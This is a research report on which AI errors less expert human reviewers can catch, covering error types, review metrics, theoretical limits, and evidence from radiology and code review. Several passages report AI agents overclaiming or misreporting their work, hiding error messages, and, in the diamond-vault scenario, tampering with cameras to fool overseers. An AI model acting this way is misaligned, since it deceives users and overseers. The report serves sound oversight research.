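# Which AI errors can less expert human reviewers reliably catch?

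## Three kinds of error, and how catching them is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks something an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a computer program, a reading of an X-ray or a research report. Some review happens before release, when developers pay people to rate a model's outputs and use the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The rest happens in use, where the reviewer is mostly the person who asked for the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that chatbot providers tell users to check the answers, and that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files and running programs) stop to ask users for approval, which makes the user the overseer as well. Software developers increasingly hand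 over a task and come back to a written account of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that this account often becomes the main record of what has changed.

Official schemes assume that reviewers are better qualified than the less expert ones considered here. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the typical overseer is an expert in the subject or someone trained to spot AI failures. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. These duties start to apply on 2 December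 2027, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

However, a reviewer who is competent in a subject may not know more than the model. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt an AI system because they hope it will do better than human experts, and then those same experts end up overseeing it. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on theoretical physics problems, the assessors at first thought that OpenAI's Astra model had answered several problems incorrectly, but its answers were right and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

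A weaker reviewer is a person who checks an output on a task that the model does better than they could unaided. The label depends on the task as well as the person. A cardiologist may be a strong reviewer of a diagnosis but a weak reviewer of the program that produced it.

### One report, three errors

Suppose a model writes a report on a drug study. The report gives the number of patients as 120 but then lists 72 men and 58 women, which makes 130. This is a surface error, meaning one that an attentive layperson can see from the output itself. Deciding which of the three numbers to correct may still require medical knowledge or the original data.

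Later, the report compares measurements taken before and after the treatment. They come from the same patients, but the model has used a statistical test for independent groups, which treats the two sets of readings as if they came from different people. This matters because a patient who starts high usually ends fairly high too. If the readings have the same spread σ before and after, and a correlation ρ between them, the standard error of the average change over n patients is σ√(2(1−ρ)/n). The test for independent groups leaves out the correlation and uses σ√(2/n). At a correlation of 0.75, that doubles the apparent uncertainty, which can hide a real effect of the drug. The report names the test and describes the patients, which is enough to reveal the mistake, but only to a reader who knows some statistics. This is an expertise error, one that is present in the output but recognisable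 only with subject knowledge.

Finally, according to the report, the model ran the whole analysis twice as a check and got the same result both times, but it actually ran the analysis only once. Statistical training can't help a reviewer catch this, because a truthful report of two matching runs could contain exactly the same words. This is a hidden error because the evidence is in the record of what the model did. Errors are also hidden when the evidence is in what the model saw or what it was aiming at.

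An omission can be any of these three kinds of error. A layperson notices when a promised table is missing, and a pharmacologist notices when a standard safety measure is missing. If the model dropped ten patients and didn't report it, neither of them can tell from the output.

Errors like those in the invented report also occur in real work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) catalogues failures by AI research agents, including conclusions drawn without any significance testing and experimental steps that an agent made up while writing its report. Hidden errors are common. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports by coding agents with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files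 small enough for the models to take in whole. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. The agents still missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final response either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The logs showed the gap every time, but a user who reads only the final response doesn't see them.

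### How an error changes kind

The errors in the drug report were sorted for an attentive layperson who has only the report. The sorting would change with a different reader, more or less time, or other tools. For example, a statistician would notice the wrong statistical test about as quickly as anyone else would notice the wrong total.

Whether an error is on the surface also depends on how much time the reviewer has. A contradiction between the second page and the twentieth is a surface error for someone who reads both pages, but it is effectively hidden from someone who reaches only the tenth. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used time limits in a sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts supervise a model and expert answers are used for scoring. The experiment needed participants who could not do the task well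 alone, so for one of its two tasks, good readers had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten to judge a program, while the correct answers about the passages came from people with no time limit.

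A search engine can help a layperson find an expertise error. Someone who thinks to look up the test in the drug report will probably learn within a minute that it is meant for separate groups. Searching helps less with harder material, such as the benchmark GPQA, whose makers wrote four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field averaged more than 30 minutes per question with full web access and got 34% right, against 25% for guessing. Experts got 65%. Checking a model's answers may be easier than answering the questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well people review.

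Other tools fully automate a check that would otherwise require expertise. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two that predate language models. Statcheck recomputes the significance values in psychology papers from the test statistics printed beside them. It found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. The GRIM test flags arithmetically impossible averages, which few readers would notice unaided, and gives a result anyone can read. For example, if twenty patients each give a whole-number score, their average cannot be 3.47, because it has to be a multiple of 0.05.

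A log is usually the useful tool for catching hidden errors. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) assembled AI-generated research projects for *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, half of them with a methodological flaw such as reporting only the best of many results. Their auditor was a language model, so the result is little direct evidence about people, but it isolates the effect of the records. With the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, hardly better than flagging at random. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones.

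A log helps only a reviewer who knows what to check in it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numbers in papers written by AI agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The obvious check, searching the files for the number, would have passed 87–95% of these misattributed values. The reviewer has to establish which run produced the number, which can itself take expertise.

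One case from Yang and colleagues shows how much the kind of error depends on the reviewer's situation. A user asked a coding agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent changed the code and said the problem was fixed, but its new routine discarded every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. A programmer could have found this error by reading the routine closely. The user found it without knowing anything about the routine, by restarting the server and getting the same errors. Someone who saw only the agent's message would have had no evidence that the repair had failed.

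### Three rates, and why accuracy misleads

Measuring review means comparing a reviewer's verdicts with the truth. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, so it and the catch rate add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags.

Papers name these error rates inconsistently, which can cause confusion. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the rate at which people judged wrong outputs correct (the false approval rate), so a high value means people trusted the outputs too much. Luo and colleagues use the same phrase for the rate at which the auditor flagged sound projects (the false alarm rate), so a high value there means the auditor was too suspicious.

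Researchers can also count the errors caught instead of the wrong outputs caught. A reviewer who sends the drug report back because of the patient count has caught the one wrong output, but only one of its three known errors. If the model then corrects only the patient count, the reviewer may approve the report next time with the wrong test and the invented second run still in it.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the most familiar score, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose 25 of 100 outputs are wrong. Reviewer A accepts everything, so A is correct about the 75 right outputs. Reviewer B flags 15 of the 25 wrong outputs and also 15 of the 75 right ones, so B is correct about 15 wrong outputs and 60 right ones. Both are 75% accurate, although A catches no errors. If the model improves until only 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, and both reviewers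 flag right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, A's accuracy rises to 95% and B's to only 79%.

| Wrong outputs in 100 | Reviewer | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | 75% | 0% | 0% | no flags |
| 25 | B | 75% | 60% | 20% | 15 of 30 |
| 5 | A | 95% | 0% | 0% | no flags |
| 5 | B | 79% | 60% | 20% | 3 of 22 |

A is now 16 points more accurate than B, despite catching no errors. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, reviewing is more accurate than accepting everything only when pc is greater than (1−p)f, that is, when the errors caught outnumber the false alarms. B breaks even when exactly 25% of outputs are wrong. Below that, B would score higher by accepting everything without looking. Accuracy gives a missed error and a false alarm equal weight, but in a drug study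 they plainly don't do equal harm.

B still has a real problem in the last row, where 19 of 22 flags are false and someone has to spend time on each one. A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch every error by flagging everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) approaches the detection of wrong outputs through signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from their readiness to raise a flag. Telling reviewers to be stricter changes their readiness, which tends to raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Improving their ability is harder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists some obstacles: poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in training, attention or motivation.

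All three rates also depend on somebody knowing the right answers, and answer keys contain mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert re-grading of 98 apparent errors on one set of physics questions, in which 86 were faults in the benchmark, 4 were the grader's mistakes and 8 were the model's. Under the uncorrected key, a reviewer who rightly accepted one of those 86 answers would have counted as approving an error. Experimenters often avoid this problem by using planted errors, which they put into a piece of work on purpose so that they know what there is to find. This makes the task somewhat artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial verification tasks that differ from overseers' actual work.

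### What "reliably" means

Explanations of low catch rates often cite two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Complete automation bias would produce figures like Reviewer A's, but so would boredom or a deadline. Confirmation bias can lead reviewers who trust the model to miss errors, and those who distrust it to find fault with sound work. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out is the only psychological bias the Act names.

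In the rest of this report, weaker reviewers catch a kind of error reliably if their catch rate is high, their false alarm rate is tolerable, and both hold across reviewers and as models improve. No single threshold fits every use. Missing four errors in ten may be acceptable in a first draft but is unacceptable in a table of doses, and how many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much work it takes to check one. The rates must hold across reviewers because an average catch rate of 60% could mean that everyone finds most errors, or that three people in five find all of them and the other two find none.

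The condition about models is the hardest to meet. The table kept B's rates fixed as errors became rarer, which favored B, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses this finding to argue that checking very accurate output can cost more, not less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a hint of a similar effect in an experiment with one AI model as the reviewer. The model checked less when the stated error rate was lower, and at a stated rate of 2%, three in four AI reviewers checked nothing, though people may behave differently.

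The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. In *TheoPhysEval*, Astra failed on one problem in the version of the test closest to real working conditions. Anthropic's Opus made more errors there, but they were subtle. Some errors made by the models ranked below those two would have been obvious to an expert. A catch rate based on a lower-ranked model's errors therefore partly measures how well people spot mistakes that stronger models no longer make.

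## Theory: what reading an output can and cannot reveal

Theory predicts that less expert reviewers will catch many errors, because checking work is often easier than doing it. They should miss errors that leave no trace in the output, however hard they look. Adding reviewers should help only if the new ones notice different things.

### When checking is easier than producing

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the standard example of an answer that is easier to check than to find. Recovering two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but someone with no idea how to find them can check a proposed answer in a split second with one multiplication.

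A reviewer can also check a citation without being able to write the legal argument. If a model claims that a court said something on page 40 of a ruling, the reviewer can turn to page 40. Tests work the same way, because a program that should sort a list but returns 3, 1, 2 is wrong however clever its code is. In all these cases, a layperson can read the small piece of evidence that shows whether the output is wrong. Surface errors can be checked this way, so weaker reviewers should do best on them.

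One failing test proves that a program is wrong, but a thousand passing tests don't prove that it is right, because a bug may affect an input that nobody tried. Approving a report likewise means accepting that every line is correct and that nothing important is missing. No line of the report points to a missing consideration, so the reviewer has to think of it unaided, and knowing what should be there is a large part of expertise.

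Properties of a whole system are hard to check for a similar reason. A commenter on the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* imagines a product built by 100 workers that works only if all of them do their part correctly. If it fails, the person who built one part can't tell whether that part was at fault without a large and expensive investigation. The essay claims that most things people buy have flaws they would have paid to avoid but never notice. Another commenter replies that buyers only need things that improve their lives, and that people gain enormously from relying on work they couldn't do themselves. Both may be right, but the reply doesn't show that buyers catch flaws, because they can benefit from a product without noticing what is wrong with it.

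Checking some work takes the same expertise as doing it. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps of proofs that leading models of the time wrote for olympiad-level problems. The grading took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, even though the experts had the official solutions. The researchers then tested 29 AI checkers on the same proofs, and the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 caught only about 14% of the wrong steps and wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct ones. A person who can follow the form of a proof but not its content would probably also accept nearly every step, though these results come from AI checkers.

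Breaking the work into small checks can help. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can rely on such checks. The main condition is that each check has a known chance of exposing an error, whatever the model answers. Freivalds' test, which checks whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, meets this condition. The reviewer picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A wrong C passes one round at most half the time, so it passes all five rounds of a five-round test at most 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. But if a reviewer carries out each round correctly only 98% of the time, and any slip makes the product look wrong, a correct product passes all five rounds only about 90% of the time.

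Small checks are much less efficient when an error could be anywhere. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one of them, a reviewer who checks requirements at random has to check 95 to get the false approval rate down to 5%. Most written reports are more like the schedule than the matrices, because nobody knows a shortcut like Freivalds' for prose.

### Identical outputs get identical verdicts

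*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the principle that a judge who can't tell two things apart has to treat them alike. If a reviewer sees only the drug report, any rule that flags the invented second run also flags a truthful report of two runs.

This leads to a limit on catch rates. A reviewer who sees only the output is in effect choosing a set A of possible outputs to flag. Let W(A) be the probability that a wrong output falls in A, and R(A) the probability that a right output does. Then W(A) is the catch rate and R(A) is the false alarm rate. The total variation distance between right and wrong outputs is defined as the largest value that W(A) − R(A) can take for any set A. Therefore:

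catch rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

The distance is 0 if wrong outputs look just like right ones, and 1 if the two never look the same. Expertise and extra time can bring a reviewer closer to the limit but can't raise it. Deciding partly at random doesn't raise it either, because that only averages over different choices of A. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts. Balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ plus half the distance.

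Suppose 90% of wrong outputs look exactly like right ones and the other 10% are unmistakable. The distance is 0.1, so a reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate can't catch more than 15% of the wrong outputs. The exact maximum is 14.5%, because the reviewer catches all the unmistakable ones, which make up 10% of the wrong outputs, but flags the lookalikes at the same 5% rate as right outputs, which adds 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%. To catch 60%, the reviewer would have to flag 56% of the right outputs.

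Reviewers can also fall well short of the limit. Xu splits a checker's shortfall into three parts: evidence missing from the output, evidence the checker lacks the knowledge to recognise, and knowledge the checker has but doesn't use. These correspond closely to hidden errors, expertise errors and overlooked surface errors.

Xu tested nine language models on spotting data leaks, in which an assistant gives one customer another customer's details. When the leaked detail was of the right type, such as someone else's address, the reply contained no sign of the leak, and the models did no better than guessing. When it was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every leak, but the models averaged only 61% balanced accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Much of the shortfall came from models not checking the type of detail, since telling them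 to do so raised their average from 59% to 84%.

The limit applies to outputs judged one at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a set of samples from one source can be much easier to classify than a single sample. Suppose a model invents a second run in every report, and one report in ten contains a visible sign of the invention. Someone who reads 22 reports then has a 90% chance of seeing at least one such sign. That would give them a reason to distrust the model, but if the model invented runs in only some of its reports, they still wouldn't know which of the other reports were affected.

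### Rewarding what looks good

Training can make wrong outputs harder to tell from right ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent's task is to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator then can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it.

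Some invented numbers show the incentive. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator values a success at 10, no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. An agent that leaves errors visible is worth 2.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 2. But if the evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, they rate it at −3, and the agent that hides errors appears to be worth 3.5. Training on these ratings favours hiding errors unless the evaluator thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is above five in six.

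Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Let J be the true average value of an agent's behaviour and J_obs its average value as the evaluator sees it. Then J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Training on the evaluator's ratings maximises J_obs. If the resulting behaviour differs from the truly best behaviour, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so E⁺ has risen, E⁻ has fallen, or both. They call a rise in E⁺ "deceptive inflation", because the agent's work looks better than it is, and a fall in E⁻ that lowers J "overjustification". Their example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was good, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

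The proof assumes unlimited feedback, a standard model of noisy human choice, and observations fully determined by events. It establishes what the training rewards, but not how often real models behave that way.

Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs helps only partly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so we can't tell from the ratings how the evaluator values each case. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated tests. It also requires knowing what evaluators believe, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can realistically model this precisely.

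*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery that people can't follow. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that looks perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable system might get around them too.

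To predict the video correctly, the model must in some sense have predicted the tampering, so people could try asking it. But they can train its answers only on cases where they already know the truth. In those cases, an honest answer is the same as the answer a person would give after watching the video. Training could therefore produce a model that predicts what people would believe, which would report that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks fine. Christiano and colleagues looked for any plausible case in which a method fails, so their argument shows that this method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

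### Asking for more than the output

The distance limit depends on what the reviewer sees, and reviewers can see more by asking for logs, rerunning the work or testing the model.

A log is most useful if the model can't alter it. Mahran shows that if the reviewer compares sources of evidence, a model that controls one of them can hide only what all the others miss. In the drug study, the server's job record would show that the analysis ran once, whereas a log written by the model might repeat the false claim.

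Someone also has to check the right entries in the record. For *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs and checks to detect when those programs failed. In four of five settings, the checks missed at least half of the failures. In three of those four, a general-purpose monitor reading the same records caught at least 82% of the failures, though it also raised many false alarms. In one of the settings, a video game, telling the agent that only its checks would call it back for repairs cut the share of failures missed from 69% to 6%.

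A rerun has to actually happen to be useful. When Xu asked models to imagine a second run under different conditions, they did no better than guessing, but they reached 90% when given an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two. Randomness increases the number of reruns needed. Detecting a difference of size ε takes a number of reruns that grows as 1/ε², so a difference half as large takes four times as many. The reviewer also has to decide what to compare. Comparing only the detail the customer had asked for missed nearly 99% of the leaks elsewhere in the reply, while comparing everything flagged 76% of the clean replies. Even an actual rerun can't catch some errors. Repeating the drug analysis would show whether its result holds up, but not whether the model had really run it twice.

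Testing the model assumes it behaves the same in tests as in use. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one that imitates it perfectly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) proposes saving the model's state and restoring it later, which lets a weak checker verify certain long computations with little computation of its own. But the checker needs control of the machine running the model, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

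### When another reviewer helps

Another option is to add a reviewer, as some hospitals do when a second radiologist reads a scan. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, and an error counts as caught if either reviewer flags it. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors, so together they catch 84%. If they miss the same errors, they still catch only 60%. If they never miss the same error, they catch everything. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of correct outputs, together they flag almost 10%.

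Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of the easier half of the errors and 30% of the harder half, an average of 60%. Together they miss 1% of the easier errors and 49% of the harder ones, so they catch 75% overall, instead of the 84% they would catch if their misses were independent. More generally, if m is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error, the share that both miss is the average of m², which equals the square of the average of m plus the variance of m. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the pair catch fewer errors than they would if their misses were independent. In the extreme case, where every reviewer catches the same 60% of errors and none catches the other 40%, ten reviewers still catch only 60%.

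*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. In a million tests, at least two of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Partial independence still helped, since taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

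AI reviewers also share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation φ, they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n−1)φ) independent reviewers. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. Human annotators' errors were less correlated, making them equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent reviewers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds didn't remove the shared errors.

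A reviewer who sees different things can be as useful as a more knowledgeable one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from a different family checked answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions as well as a much stronger model did. A stronger checker did better on open-ended trivia questions, where the checker needs facts that the first model lacks. Mahran requires that an added reviewer be able to tell apart two cases that look the same to all the others. One person with the server's job records can tell that the second run in the drug report was invented, which ten people reading only the report can't do.

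## Records of human review: radiology and code

Radiologists have checked other radiologists' work for decades, and programmers have done the same with other programmers' code. Hospitals store scans with the written reports, so another doctor can read the same scan years later. Software projects store each proposed change with the reviewers' comments. Unlike most experiments, these archives record real work done under ordinary pressure. Their main weakness is that they identify only the errors somebody eventually noticed.

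In double reading, two or more radiologists interpret the same images. The second reader may see the first one's report or work without it (blinded reading). Some screening programmes call a patient back if either reader sees something suspicious, while others send disagreements to a third reader for arbitration. Double reading takes a lot of time. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, cite research on Norwegian hospitals that double-read a third of all examinations, which took an estimated 20–25% of all working hours.

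### Overlooked and misread abnormalities

Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, classes 60–80% of radiologists' errors as perceptual, meaning that the radiologist doesn't notice an abnormality that is visible in the image. The other 20–40% are cognitive errors, in which the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means.

Eye tracking shows that radiologists can miss an abnormality in several ways, and *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes three. The radiologist's eyes may never land on the abnormality, or they may land on it for less than the half-second to a second needed to recognise it. The radiologist may also look at it for long enough but dismiss it as unimportant, which is an error of judgement rather than perception. Hospitals don't track radiologists' eyes, so researchers count all missed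 abnormalities as perceptual errors. The 60–80% therefore probably includes some abnormalities that the radiologist saw and dismissed.

Brady also breaks down 1,269 errors that doctors at a US Army medical centre discussed over eight years. In 42%, the radiologist failed to report a visible abnormality, with no more specific explanation. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. In 7%, the abnormality was outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a scan. Faulty reasoning accounted for only 9%. All of these radiologists were fully qualified, so most of the errors probably came from lapses of attention rather than a lack of knowledge.

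Even so, most perceptual errors are expertise errors rather than surface errors, although a layperson can sometimes confirm one that somebody else has found. Brady quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that an abnormality can look obvious to jurors once someone has pointed it out. They probably wouldn't have found it themselves, because they don't know what a normal scan looks like.

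Hindsight makes these errors look easier to catch than they were. In one study that Brady lists, reviewers examined earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they didn't know about the later findings, and in 75% when they did. A second reader might therefore have missed a tumour at the time even if an archive describes it as visible in retrospect.

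Error rates also depend on which cases are counted. According to Waite and colleagues, radiologists make errors in about 4% of ordinary examinations, but in about 33% of those that contain an abnormality. The two figures are consistent if about one examination in eight is abnormal and nearly all the errors are misses. The 4% figure is low mainly because most scans are normal, just as a reviewer who accepts every output has a low error rate when most outputs are right.

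### What a second radiologist finds

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading, excluding those only about screening, mammography or checking trainees' reports. Depending on the study, the two readings had significant discrepancies in 0.4% to 22% of examinations. The lowest rate came from 1,081 emergency head scans that neuroradiologists re-read, and the highest from 773 cases referred to a children's hospital. In two large audits of about 11,000 examinations each, the readers disagreed on 2.7% and 4.4%. Many disagreements had no effect on treatment. In one study of abdominal and pelvic injuries, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but care changed for only 2.3% of the patients.

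A discrepancy isn't always an error. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a 13-year-old boy who fed pigeons and had become short of breath. One radiologist thought his lung scan showed an allergic reaction to the birds, and another thought it showed a disease of the veins in the lungs. Each had good arguments, so the report mentioned both possibilities.

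Radiologists also disagree with themselves. In an experiment that Brady cites, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal scans, half of which they had reported on before. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Counting every changed report as a caught error would therefore overstate how many errors second readers catch.

Reports changed more often when the second reader was a subspecialist, a radiologist who focuses on one part of the body or one group of patients. However, these studies usually treated the subspecialist's reading as the correct answer, so any change counted as an improvement. Two of the studies had a final diagnosis for some patients, and for those patients the subspecialist's reading was more accurate 84% and 90% of the time. Other hospitals had also referred these cases, which may have been unusually difficult.

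A study of body scans that non-specialists had reported on outside normal hours offers a fairer comparison. Core members of the hospital's abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the 742 reports they checked, compared with 2.0% of 561 for secondary members. The more specialised reviewers flagged discrepancies at over twice the rate on apparently similar work, though the study doesn't establish how many were real errors.

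Most archives can't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows what both readers missed. Some of the studies in Geijer and Geijer's review allow an estimate, because they give the share of known abnormalities found by one reader and by two. For example, one reader found 64% of lung nodules on CT scans, and two readers together found 79%. The second reader therefore caught 42% of the nodules that the first one missed (15 of 36 percentage points). The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to the published figures.

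| Examination | Abnormalities found by one reader | Found by two readers | Second reader's catch rate for the first reader's misses | Healthy cases flagged, by one reader and by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 55% | 12%, 19% |
| Bowel X-rays | 68% | 82% | 44% | 4%, 9% |
| Lung nodules on CT | 64% | 79% | 42% | not given |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 19% | 8%, 13% |

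In every row, the second reader found a much smaller share of the first reader's misses than a single reader finds of all abnormalities. For lung nodules, the shares were 42% and 64%. They would be equal if the readers' misses were independent, so what one radiologist overlooks tends to be hard for the next one too. A third reader of the nodule scans found 38% of what the first two had missed, raising the total found to 87%. These are rough estimates because the single-reader figures are averages over several people. Two studies of bowel X-rays in the review found that a second reading made almost no difference.

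Second readers catch extra errors but also add false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening mammograms. The first readers called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers, who didn't see the first decisions, called back another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about one in seven, compared with about one in five of the women called back by the first readers. These counts leave out any cancers that both readers missed, so they don't show what share of the first readers' misses the second readers caught.

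### When the second reader sees the first report

A second reader who has seen the first report may repeat its mistakes. In Brady's breakdown of 1,269 errors, 6% came from uncritical reliance on an earlier report. Onder and colleagues describe a man who had regular neck scans after cancer of the larynx. The scans also showed the tops of his lungs, where successive reports mentioned harmless-looking scarring. A tumour was growing inside the scarred area, but the radiologists relied on the previous reports and repeatedly missed it until it was large.

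Screening data show how common this kind of influence is, though mostly for flags rather than misses. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analyses records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres in England. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back, the second reader was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. Disagreements went to arbitration, so if the second reader agreed, the woman was called back without another review. When the second reader was blinded, the odds of a woman being called back were about 8% lower, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found, so following the first reader mostly added false alarms in this setting.

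*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research with the opposite result for call-backs, in which blinded readers called back more women and found more cancers. Arbitration may explain the difference, because it removes many unnecessary call-backs while missing few cancers. The same article notes that reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers look up the first decision, so it can be hard to tell from the records who was really blinded.

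There is less evidence about whether second readers also copy approvals, which matters more for catching errors. Geijer and Geijer cite a review of CT scans that found major discrepancies in 2.4% of cases overall, with a lower rate when the second reader had seen the first report. Those second readers may have accepted the first readers' errors, or the report may have helped them understand the images and avoid needless disagreements. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI suggestions on mammograms can distinguish between these explanations.

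### Which security defects code reviewers miss

In code review, a programmer submits a change and a tool shows the old and new lines side by side. One or more colleagues comment on the change, the programmer revises it, and a reviewer approves it before it is added to the main program. In *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, Yang, Gao and colleagues survey 327 studies of this process published between 2013 and 2025. One of these studies found that unreviewed changes were twice as likely as reviewed ones to introduce defects.

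The most detailed comparison of caught and missed defects concerns Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) used a case-control design, looking for differences between reviews that had caught a security defect and reviews that had missed one. To find the first group, they searched the comments on 404,878 proposed changes for 105 words such as "overflow" and "race", then read the matches and kept 516 reviews. To find the second, they took 239 security defects that the project had later fixed and traced each to the changes that had introduced it. This gave 374 reviews in which someone had approved a faulty change.

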